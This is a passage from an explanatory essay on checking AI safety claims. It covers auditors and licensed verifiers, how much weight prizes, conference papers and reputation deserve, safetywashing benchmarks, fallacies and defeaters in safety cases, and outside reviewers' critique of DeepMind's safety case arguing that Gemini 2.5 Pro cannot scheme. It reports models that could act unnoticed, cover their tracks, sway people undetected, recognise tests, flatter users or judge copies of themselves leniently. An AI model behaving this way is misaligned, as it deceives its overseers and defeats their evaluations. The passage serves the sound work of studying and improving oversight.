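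OpenAI's terms fall short of employee-like access, as the critics say, but they allow more than the few days of testing that evaluators often get before a release. OpenAI also has a new reason to be careful about publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the same week over what the state called a loss of control over OpenAI's agents. The state's lawyers could presumably use an unfavourable audit.

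### The case for and against licensed verifiers

Some reformers want to create a government-supervised market in private verification. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit run by Andrew Freedman, proposes that the government set standards for outcomes and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would receive some protection from lawsuits. Verifiers that failed to uphold the standards could lose their licences. Freedman argues that this would separate technical facts from the political choice of how much risk to allow.

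Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, made a related case in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislators lack the specialised knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation doesn't hold companies to account. They suggested that private regulators could compete to find better methods, as long as the government judged them by results. Their version requires companies to buy the regulators' services, whereas Fathom's is optional.

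Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar bill, SB 813, in California in 2025. Its early form would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in personal injury lawsuits. Under the voluntary credential that California adopted in September 2026, as under these plans, the state approves the auditing organisation but the developer decides whether to hire it.

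Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks such a market would repeat the failure of the rating agencies. Verifiers would compete for the developers who pay them by working quickly, charging low prices and checking only what the government's minimum rules required. He doubts that customers would correct this. The buyer of a building wants strict fire rules because she could be inside during a fire, but the buyer of an AI product may prefer a lax verifier if most of the potential harm would fall on other people. He also doubts that punishment after the event is a strong deterrent, since the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

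Freedman's side better addresses the shortage of expertise in government, but Scholl better explains what verifiers would be paid to do. Protection from lawsuits makes Scholl's objection more serious, because a mistaken certificate would also make it harder for victims to get compensation. The threat of losing a licence would work only if the government could identify lax verifiers before a disaster. Because catastrophes are rare, a poor verifier could keep a clean record for years.

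Scholl adds that assigning verifiers at random, one remedy proposed for rating agencies, would destroy the competition that is meant to improve their methods. The government could preserve competition by planting faults in test models, measuring how many each verifier finds, and assigning more work to those that find the most. Verifiers would then compete to find faults instead of to please developers. The Gujarat experiment similarly rewarded auditors for accuracy in its second year.

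### Who could choose, pay and check the auditors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each for the leading companies in 2025. At the prices that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest assurance level, $10 million would buy 17 to 33 audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Companies could still pressure it by threatening to stop contributing, so the payments would have to be compulsory or fixed years ahead.

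If a fund picks the assessor, a developer can't shop for a lenient one. Picking at random also stops assessors from winning work by cultivating the fund's managers. But frontier AI has few qualified assessors, and some of them specialise. A biosecurity team, for example, would be a poor choice to study a coding agent's permissions. The fund could draw at random from those qualified to assess each claim, and rotate them so that none works with one developer for too long.

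Cooling-off periods delay an assessor's move to a company she has assessed, which gives her less reason to treat it as a future employer. They can also apply to staff who leave a developer and want to audit it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols. In the talks that Reuters described, the companies were worried about evaluators moving from one developer to its rival, and one idea was to ban them from working at two laboratories at once. This would protect secrets, but it could make an evaluator more dependent on her only client. A rule meant to protect independence should restrict jobs and shares in the company under audit rather than experience with its competitors.

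Someone also has to audit the auditors, because neither central payment nor a cooling-off period would have made QinetiQ read the Nimrod reports. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the work of firms that audit listed companies. In about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the Board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The Board deliberately selects risky audits, so the failure rate across all audits is probably lower, but readers of the audited accounts would not have discovered these failures on their own.

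A similar body for AI could repeat a random sample of audits with the same access as the original team, and test auditors on models with planted faults. It would need its own technical staff, because a panel that only checked whether auditors had completed the required steps could approve a safety case as flawed as the Nimrod's. It would also need a protected channel for auditors to report interference, as Koivula and Tlaie recommend, and the power to punish developers that retaliate.

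## What publications, awards and a good name are worth as evidence

Embedded evaluators work with a developer's own systems and staff, but a developer may also cite approval from people who have never seen the system it wants to release. Suppose the supplier of the invoice agent adds a page about itself to the safety case. The page lists 40 papers at leading AI conferences, a prize for responsible AI, a famous professor on the advisory board and a public promise never to release an unsafe product.

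All of this may be true. To weigh it, a reviewer has to ask who judged what, and by which standard.

| Item | Who judged what | Standard | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | A few reviewers judged each manuscript. | Soundness, clarity, originality and importance | Evidence that the findings apply to this agent |
| Prize | A jury judged an entry that the supplier wrote. | The jury's own criteria | Evidence that anyone on the jury examined the agent |
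| Famous adviser | Other scientists judged her earlier research. | Its value to her field | Evidence that she studied the agent and could have delayed its release |
| Public promise | Nobody has judged it yet. | The supplier's own wording | Evidence that the supplier kept the promise for this version |

The gap is smaller if one of the papers reports a test of the invoice agent itself. That test is direct evidence, and the conference's acceptance of the paper is a modest reason to trust the paper's account of it.

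### What a prize adds

Suppose 30% of developers with safe systems would win a certain prize, and so would 25% of developers with unsafe ones. The prize then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 (30 divided by 25), which would raise a 50% probability that a system is safe to about 55%. A developer would need nine such prizes, from juries that judged independently, to match one pass in the illustrative test with a ratio of 4.75. The juries are unlikely to be independent, because a developer that has won one prize is better known when it enters for the next.

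The supplier can also enter many competitions and mention only its wins. If it enters ten with these odds, it has about a 97% chance of at least one win if its system is safe and a 94% chance if it isn't. The ratio for "an award-winning developer" is then only 1.03.

Once a reviewer has examined the underlying data, the prize may add nothing. Suppose the jury knew only whether each system had passed the illustrative test, which 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones pass. It gave the prize to 30.3% of the developers whose systems had passed and 23.7% of those whose systems had failed. These rates produce the same overall figures, 30% for developers with safe systems and 25% for those with unsafe ones. But among developers with the same test result, those with safe systems and those with unsafe ones win equally often. For a reviewer who already knows the result, the prize therefore has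 a likelihood ratio of 1, and counting it would mean counting the test twice. The prize could add evidence only if the jury had information she lacks, in which case she should ask for it.

### What acceptance by a conference shows

Conference papers are reviewed more carefully than most prize entries, and researchers have measured how reliable that review is. NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they re-examined the results and looked at what had become of the papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, without telling either committee that a second one was reading the same paper, and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become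 More Arbitrary* (2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 figures may slightly overstate the disagreement, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that had given them better scores.

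In the 2021 results, one committee accepted about 49% of the papers that the other committee accepted and 15% of the papers that the other committee rejected, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 for the claim that a second committee would also accept the paper. This is useful evidence of other researchers' opinion, but it doesn't establish that the paper is correct. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references.

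Many of the split decisions were about borderline papers. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because each had a flaw that the chairs considered fatal. A safety case that relies on a published result could therefore depend on a paper with a serious flaw that only a second committee would have caught.

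Reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their citation counts seven years later. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak, at 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They estimated that personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was. They warned against judging researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences.

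The same warning applies to the supplier's 40 papers. At an acceptance rate of about 25%, a company that submits 160 average papers can expect to get about 40 accepted. The count depends as much on the size of the research department as on the quality of its work.

The 2021 experiment also provides some evidence about honours. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for a talk or a "spotlight". One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. Random selection would have produced about one match. The chairs also consider whether a paper will interest a broad audience, so Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that this choice may be more subjective than scoring. A prize jury choosing one winner from many good entries faces a similar task.

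### Citations and industry money

Developers may point out that other scientists often cite their work, while critics reply that industry money has compromised the whole field. Both sides use figures that cover less than they seem to.

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the popular figure that papers from industry are 73% more likely to be highly cited. That figure refers to papers published in 2015. By 2020, papers written only by industry researchers were about 74% more likely than those written only by academics to be among the 10% most cited. When Liang and colleagues adjusted for research field, publication year, and team size and seniority, the gap in citations between the two groups shrank by about 30%. The academic teams' papers were more novel by their measures.

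*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten conferences between 2018 and 2022. Papers that acknowledged industry funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with other funding and 10 for those with none. The correlation between funding type and citations was 0.133. Squaring it shows that funding accounts for about 1.8% of the variation, not 13.3% as the paper mistakenly concludes. Funding type is therefore a poor guide to how many citations a particular paper will get.

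Neither study measured whether the papers were correct. Researchers cite tools they have used, and companies publish many of those tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. A developer may therefore have thousands of citations for excellent software without ever having studied how its agents behave when nobody is watching.

The critics' best-known figures come from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which looked for financial ties to big technology companies among computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. A tie could be a research grant, job, internship or doctoral scholarship at any time in someone's career. The paper found ties for 97% of the faculty who had published on AI ethics and 88% of those who worked on AI.

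These percentages leave out everyone whose history was unknown. The 97% is 32 people out of 33, but another 16 in the group had websites with too little information. If we count all 49, the share with a proven tie is 65%. For AI faculty, it falls from 88% to 56%. The true shares are probably higher than these minimums, but the published percentages are likely too high because people with ties were easier to classify. A single grant was enough to establish a tie, whereas ruling one out required a full career history.

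Hiscott (2025) repeats all three figures in *Smokescreen* to argue for regulation, without mentioning that the 73% concerns papers from 2015 or that the other two leave out people with unknown funding. Her concern that commercial interests may distort research is reasonable, but the figures don't measure distortion. If the supplier's famous professor vouches for the invoice agent, a reviewer should ask who funds that professor rather than rely on the average for her profession.

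### "Safetywashing"

A research record may look relevant because much of it is labelled "safety". *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), by a group led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tested whether common safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure anything other than a model's general abilities. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in those abilities as progress on safety.

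The main analysis had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They calculated one capability score for each model, using the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two orders are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

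They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting people's attempts to get around safety training | −31.4% |
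| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. A company could raise these scores simply by training a larger model, then announce that its models had become safer. The same increase in capability would tend to give the model more knowledge about weapons.

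A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with general ability. If a model avoids misconceptions because it knows more, its developer can still use the result to support a claim about misconceptions. But it is a mistake to present good scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA as two independent signs that the model is safe, when both may mainly reflect its general ability. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a badly designed test might measure nothing useful.

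Ren and colleagues tested models from early 2024, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the correlations they found can change as models improve. They suspected that some older robustness tests had measured a separate property in earlier models but had since come to track general performance. They therefore recommended that creators of new safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability. By 2026 the debate about safety scores also covered whether tests resembled real use and whether models recognised them as tests. A developer could follow the recommendation and still have both problems.

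Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which people treat work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. A reviewer can guard against this by asking whether she would still consider a paper relevant to the safety case if an ordinary product team had written it.

### Eminent advisers and public promises

The tobacco industry used papers, advisers and promises together. In 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to "accept an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility", above every other consideration in their business. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the companies had already privately accepted the studies' conclusions.

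The companies also set up a research council with distinguished scientists on its advisory board. By 1986 the council claimed to have provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. The people in charge of the funding, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. In a 1990 trial over a cigarette maker's liability, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the council's grants.

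Abdalla and Abdalla compare this with the technology industry's support for AI ethics, such as Google's announcement that it had released more than 200 papers on responsible AI. They don't claim that technology companies intend to manipulate researchers, and they consider the comparison imperfect, partly because tobacco does much more obvious harm. The tobacco case still shows that a company can have many genuine papers and a respected board behind it even when its product is deadly.

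An adviser's name counts as evidence only if she has examined the system and has some influence over it. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study AI's effects on society. Some members from outside the industry later concluded that they had no power in it and mainly gave it legitimacy. If the supplier's professor has tested the invoice agent and signed a report, the report counts as expert judgement, and a reviewer can question her methods. Her place on the board adds little. Staff also leave or are dismissed, as three safety researchers at OpenAI were in October 2026, so a list of eminent employees can become outdated before the product does.

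A promise is weak evidence when the developer gives up nothing by making it. If nearly every developer promises to put safety first, those with unsafe systems do so about as often as the rest, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An action that costs the developer money is harder to imitate. When OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests, it gave up income that a less careful company might have taken. This is some evidence that OpenAI will act on bad results, but not that its next model is safe. But when Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", the terms that OpenAI published two months later were narrower.

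### Whether reputation belongs in the case at all

One position is that a safety case should leave reputation out. Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a prize or a famous name, and readers may give it far too much weight. They may also judge a doubtful test result more generously because they admire the people who produced it. If reputation counted, developers would have a reason to spend money on prizes and advisory boards instead of better tests. NeurIPS takes this approach to papers by having authors remove their names before review.

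The other position is that reputation deserves a low weight. Any evidence with a likelihood ratio other than 1 contains some information, so a reviewer who ignores it will be slightly less accurate. She probably knows the developer's reputation anyway, and writing down the ratio she gives it, say 1.2, lets colleagues challenge an influence that would otherwise be hidden. Bishop and colleagues come close to this position by ranking arguments from staff skill below statistical reasoning but not rejecting them.

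In most cases the first position is better, because counting a prize improves accuracy so little. After a pass in the illustrative test, the probability that a system is safe is 83%, and even a completely independent prize with a ratio of 1.2 would raise it only to 85%. That increase is too small to rescue a weak case and unnecessary for a strong one. It isn't worth the risk that a board of directors will remember the prize instead of the test.

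A reviewer who leaves out a good reputation should still count a bad one. Suppose investigators have caught 2% of developers with safe systems and 10% of those with unsafe ones misreporting a safety test. If a developer has been caught, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, which lowers a 50% probability that its system is safe to about 17%. If it hasn't, the ratio is about 1.09, which raises the probability only to about 52%. With figures like these, a reviewer should treat misreporting as serious counter-evidence but give a developer almost no credit for a clean history.

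Reputation also matters more when a reviewer can't see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative in its study of the company's research, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's conclusion. METR's record of past judgements is a better basis for that decision than its fame.

### When a past record is informative

A source's record supports a new safety claim if it consists of earlier safety claims on similar questions that someone later checked. Suppose a developer's safety team has assessed 50 systems, and later tests and incidents showed that 30 were sound and 20 had serious faults. The team had called 27 of the sound systems (90%) and four of the faulty ones (20%) safe. For a similar system, the team's approval is therefore 4.5 times as likely if the system is sound as if it is faulty, and it raises a 50% probability that the system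 is sound to about 82%.

A team's share of correct claims is not enough to calculate the likelihood ratio of its approval. If 95% of a company's products are harmless, a team that approves everything will be right 95% of the time, yet its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. The record has to include systems with faults, so that a reviewer can see how often the team noticed the faults.

She also needs the complete record, with every claim written down before anyone knew the answer. A team that publishes its successes and leaves out its mistakes is doing what the supplier did with its prizes. A short record is weak evidence. If a team got all ten of its checked claims right, its true error rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

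Few AI developers have a record that meets these conditions, but partial records exist. METR found that Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 had missed some minor misconduct, and later that a public risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations missed failures that appeared when the company used a model for long tasks. Each of these is a checked result on a question similar to those in a safety case, so a reviewer can learn more from them than from a long list of conference papers. The checks are too few, and too dependent on what outsiders were allowed to examine, to give a reliable error rate.

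A record also loses value when the questions change. A team that was right about chatbots may be wrong about agents that work for weeks without supervision. A change of staff reduces its value too, even if the company keeps its name, because the record is evidence about the people and methods that produced it.

### The research record of an AI system

Developers increasingly use AI models for safety work, such as reading transcripts and looking for flaws in other models. A developer may offer a model's scientific achievements as a reason to trust its opinion on safety. Those achievements would matter most in what Clymer and colleagues call a deference argument, which relies on AI advisers judging a system to be safe.

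The most impressive achievements so far are in mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. If Lean accepts a proof, readers can be almost certain, without trusting the model, that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

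For the same reason, the proofs are weak evidence of the model's judgement on safety. Lean checked the theorems, but no comparable program can confirm that an agent will stay within its authorised scope. A model can produce many wrong proofs and keep only those that pass, but it may never get a signal that its opinion about safety was wrong. Readers also cannot calculate an error rate from a list of successes unless they know how many problems the model attempted.

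Mathematical skill may help a model find errors in a safety argument, so its record in mathematics has some relevance. But that record is evidence of ability, and a reviewer also needs to know whether the model will report the errors it finds. Among the chat models Ren and colleagues tested in 2024, the more capable ones were more likely to repeat the answer the user preferred. Newer models may behave differently, but a developer that asks a model to review its safety case would obviously prefer to hear that the case is sound.

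The records that bear directly on safety work are much less impressive. In Anthropic's benchmark of August 2026, the tested model agreed with experienced researchers about proposals for safety research only 60% of the time. Ryan Greenblatt found that the AI agents that helped him investigate the Hugging Face incident were often wrong or overconfident. These findings should count for more than hundreds of theorems in assessing an AI reviewer.

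A developer could build a better record by giving the model old safety cases, some with flaws that experts have since confirmed and some without, and counting how often it approves each kind. The cases must not appear in its training data, or the model might remember the answers. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new version. Even then, the model might recognise that it is being tested, or judge other companies' systems honestly but be lenient towards a copy of itself. The developer should therefore include some flawed cases about closely related models, disguised as routine work, and calculate the approval rate for those separately.

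## How reviewers find and correct misleading assurances

A safety case can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim may be faulty. Reviewers can learn to look for such faults, but two people who read the same safety case may find very different ones.

### Two reviewers and three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) searched industrial safety cases for fallacies, or faulty steps of reasoning. They collected eight public safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two team members read each one separately, marked every passage where the reasoning seemed wrong, and then agreed on a joint list.

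| Subject of the safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The reviewers later decided that one of A's three findings in the Swiss case was sound reasoning after all.

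The reviewers disagreed over the first case partly because the developers had repeated one weak inference many times, and B marked every instance while A stopped after the first few. Apart from that type of fallacy, A found ten faults and B found three, with none in common. Each reviewer objected to two passages as ambiguous, but they chose different ones.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. In the third case, B found four of the ten faults on A's list, or 40%. If B found 40% of all the faults, B's eight findings imply a total of about 20, which is about six more than the 14 on the joint list. This assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. If both reviewers mostly noticed the obvious ones, they missed more than six.

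Two of the three safety cases were preliminary, and the reviewers expected to find fallacies, so the study can't show how common fallacies are. It is better evidence that a company shouldn't rely on a single reviewer.

### Fallacies that make weak assurances look strong

The team then went through five general lists of fallacies and kept 33 entries that seemed likely to occur in safety arguments. Five of these 33 are especially useful for judging audits, records and reputation.

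| Entry | The mistake | Example from an AI safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to improper or anonymous authority | The developer relies on someone who isn't an authority on the question, or doesn't name the authority. | A famous mathematician vouches for an agent's access controls. |
| Appeal to common practice | The developer treats a method as good enough because others use it. | "All the leading companies run this benchmark." |
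| Irrelevant premise | The developer offers a fact that has no bearing on the claim. | A list of company policies appears as evidence that an agent obeys its instructions. |
| Fallacious composition | The developer concludes that a system is safe because its parts are, without considering how they interact. | Two agents pass separate tests and then work together. |
| Ignoring available counter-evidence | The developer makes a claim without addressing known evidence against it. | The safety case leaves out a failure during a pilot. |

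In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues point out that the "authority" in a safety case is often something other than a person, such as a committee, a standard or the system's pedigree. A standard that is a proper authority on one question can be an improper one on another. For example, a developer might improperly cite a management standard as evidence of how often its agent fails.

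The airspace cases contain real examples of two of these mistakes. In the first, the developers offered four facts as evidence that the design of a flight crew training course was valid, but only one concerned validity. The others stated that someone had specified parts of the course. In the third, both reviewers noticed that the developers had argued the whole airspace would be safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region.

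Another entry, "arguing from ignorance", applies to trouble-free records. A developer commits this fallacy by supporting a claim only with the fact that nobody has found evidence against it. Greenwell and colleagues make an exception if the developer can point to a sufficiently thorough search. "No reported incidents" may therefore be good evidence, but only if someone looked thoroughly enough for incidents.

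The list leaves out fallacies that involve deliberate deception, because the team assumed that safety cases contain none. It also leaves out wishful thinking, since the team thought nobody would openly argue that a system is safe because they want it to be. A reviewer can use the list to find honest mistakes in what a developer has written, but not results the developer has hidden. In the Nimrod case, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards were still open, so a reviewer would have had to count them in the reports herself.

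When the team published the list, they had not tested whether it makes reviewers more accurate. They planned trials in which students and engineers would look for fallacies with and without the list.

### Listing the ways a claim could fail

A reviewer can also start from the claim instead of the developer's argument. She lists every defeater, or reason to doubt the claim, that she can think of, then tries to rule each one out. Engineers call this eliminative argumentation, because confidence grows as the reviewer eliminates reasons for doubt.

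*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as the invoice agent opening a payroll folder during its pilot. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the possibility that the agent recognised that the test invoices were simulated. If it did, it might still be safe, but the test would no longer be a reason to think so.

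Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters central to their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want developers to record the search, and the answer to each defeater, in the safety case itself, just as engineers keep a hazard log. They worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. Outside reviewers are a good defence against it, but they usually arrive after the developer has built its argument. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a counter-case, a full argument that the top claim is false.

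*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives reviewers four places to look for doubts:

- The conclusion may not follow logically from the sub-claims.
- The evidence may be poor or insufficient.
- A logically valid step may rest on something that isn't true where the company will use the system.
- Conditions outside the developer's control may change.

The reviewer then records what happened to each defeater. A short record for the invoice agent might look like this:

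| Defeater | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can use passwords that it finds in old e-mails. | Answered | The company removed the passwords, and the agent failed to get in when engineers repeated the test with stolen ones. |
| The agent may recognise simulated invoices. | Open | Nobody has measured how often it does. |
| The supplier may update the model without notice. | Accepted | The contract requires two weeks' notice, and the company accepts the risk that the supplier breaks it. |

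Two answered defeaters can't make up for an open one that would make the main test worthless.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe how six outside reviewers examined it. By their account, the argument has two parts:

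1. A misaligned model needs two abilities to cause severe harm. It must be as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled humans, and it must have at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about its own circumstances and can use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as its results on five tests of stealth and eleven tests of situational awareness indicate.

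The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly and publishing its tests. They first read the case separately. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and criticised the other's work. Their final list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind expected its case to hold in the near future despite the defeaters it knew about, but it didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

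Several of the new defeaters concern the first part of the argument. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might find the facts it needs in its instructions, and one with only situational awareness might persuade employees to relax their supervision. If either ability alone can be enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both. It tested for both, so it could repair this step if the tests are good enough.

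The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. They cited a faulty CrowdStrike security update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and an erroneous software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold for financial losses at $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was below that threshold, but the CrowdStrike losses probably exceed it, which makes that incident a counterexample to the premise as DeepMind wrote it. Both incidents were accidents, though, so they are only indirect evidence about how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need.

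The strongest criticism is of the situational awareness tests. Nine of the eleven require the model to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. A model might fail all nine because it is bad at using software tools, even if it understands its situation well.

The evidence about stealth was mixed. The reviewers found that two of the five tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, including one in which the model had to cover its tracks. They considered another test to be weak evidence against the claim. In that test, AI models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

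The reviewers reasoned in terms of likelihood ratios and concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly at these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They didn't publish any ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

They also wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's reliance on its tests, on human supervision, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the company. These are more modest than the counter-cases Bloomfield and Rushby proposed, because they are meant to show only that DeepMind hasn't justified its conclusion, not that the model could cause severe harm.

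The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for deploying a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make that decision or published it as research. If it was research, some of the gaps are less serious, but another company would still be wrong to cite the case as proof that the model is safe.

### A target without a derivation

Some of the same people tried writing their own safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). It is for a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software. The safety case's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.

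The team listed 18 defeaters in a table, with the part of the case each attacks, its status and its severity. They marked one as superseded because they had replaced the assumption it attacked. The others were still unresolved, and the team rated six of them highly severe. Recording severity separately from status is useful because a defeater that is easy to fix can still be dangerous until someone fixes it. The team also considered it a serious possibility that employees would change their behaviour unpredictably as they got used to the agent, but thought that no further evidence or argument could settle the matter.

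One defeater is that the team had not derived the 1 in 10,000 target from anything or stated how confident they were of meeting it. They had divided the target among the causes of harm, with 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes by the agent and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. These figures add up correctly, but they are arbitrary if the target is. The "pseudo-precision" entry in the fallacy list fits this problem well.

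The team rated the missing derivation as moderately severe, which seems too lenient. The company could meet every target in the case and still take an unacceptable risk. Its definition of unacceptable harm includes a single death, and a 1 in 10,000 chance every three months is about 4 in 10,000 a year. Someone has to decide whether that risk is tolerable, and explain why, before the company collects evidence that it has met the target.

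The team used two further techniques to find what the case had left out. They compared it with British government advice on employees who betray their organisation, which led them to notice that they had not considered an agent that helps a malicious employee. They also asked whether the argument was coherent only because someone had suppressed something, for example by leaving out awkward facts or drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. They found no such problem, but they had written the case themselves, so this is weak evidence that there was none.

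Reviewers also ask the decision-maker to list the parts of the case she doesn't understand and to say which of them her decision depends on. For each of those, she has to learn more, explain why she can trust someone else's understanding, or decline to decide.

The exercise changed both the document and the decision. The team had set out to decide whether RobotCorp should use the agent, but ended with the smaller question of whether to pay for more safety measures and evidence.

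### A safety case to correct

A reviewer can combine these methods in six steps. In an invented example, a company has tried an AI agent on its computer help desk for six months and must decide whether to keep it. The agent resets passwords, repairs settings and installs approved software. The developer claims that it leaves its authorised scope in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and supplies this file:

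| Item | What the developer says about it |
|---|---|
| Summary of 30,000 test tasks | The agent never left its scope, so it meets the limit with 95% confidence. |
| Three reports, each on a suite of 10,000 test tasks | Three separate suites confirm the result. |
| Report of a two-week audit | Independent auditors found no departure from the agent's scope. |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The developer manages AI risks to an international standard. |
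| Twelve conference papers | The developer's researchers are leaders in their field. |
| Prize for responsible AI | Outside experts have recognised the developer's work. |
| Six months of use | Nobody has reported an incident. |

### Step 1: name the claim that each item supports

The reviewer writes next to each item the claim it would support if it were entirely accurate. The tests, the audit and the six months of use are about what the agent does. The certificate is about the developer's management, the papers are about other systems, and the prize reflects a jury's opinion of the developer, so none of these three supports the claim about the agent.

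She also asks where the limit came from. The help desk handles about 10,000 tasks a month, so the claim allows almost one departure a month. The company decides it can tolerate this if each departure is minor, and records its reason.

### Step 2: ask how likely each item is if the claim is false

To keep the arithmetic simple, she compares two possible agents. One leaves its scope once in 100,000 tasks, so the claim is true. The other leaves it once in 10,000 tasks, just often enough to make the claim false.

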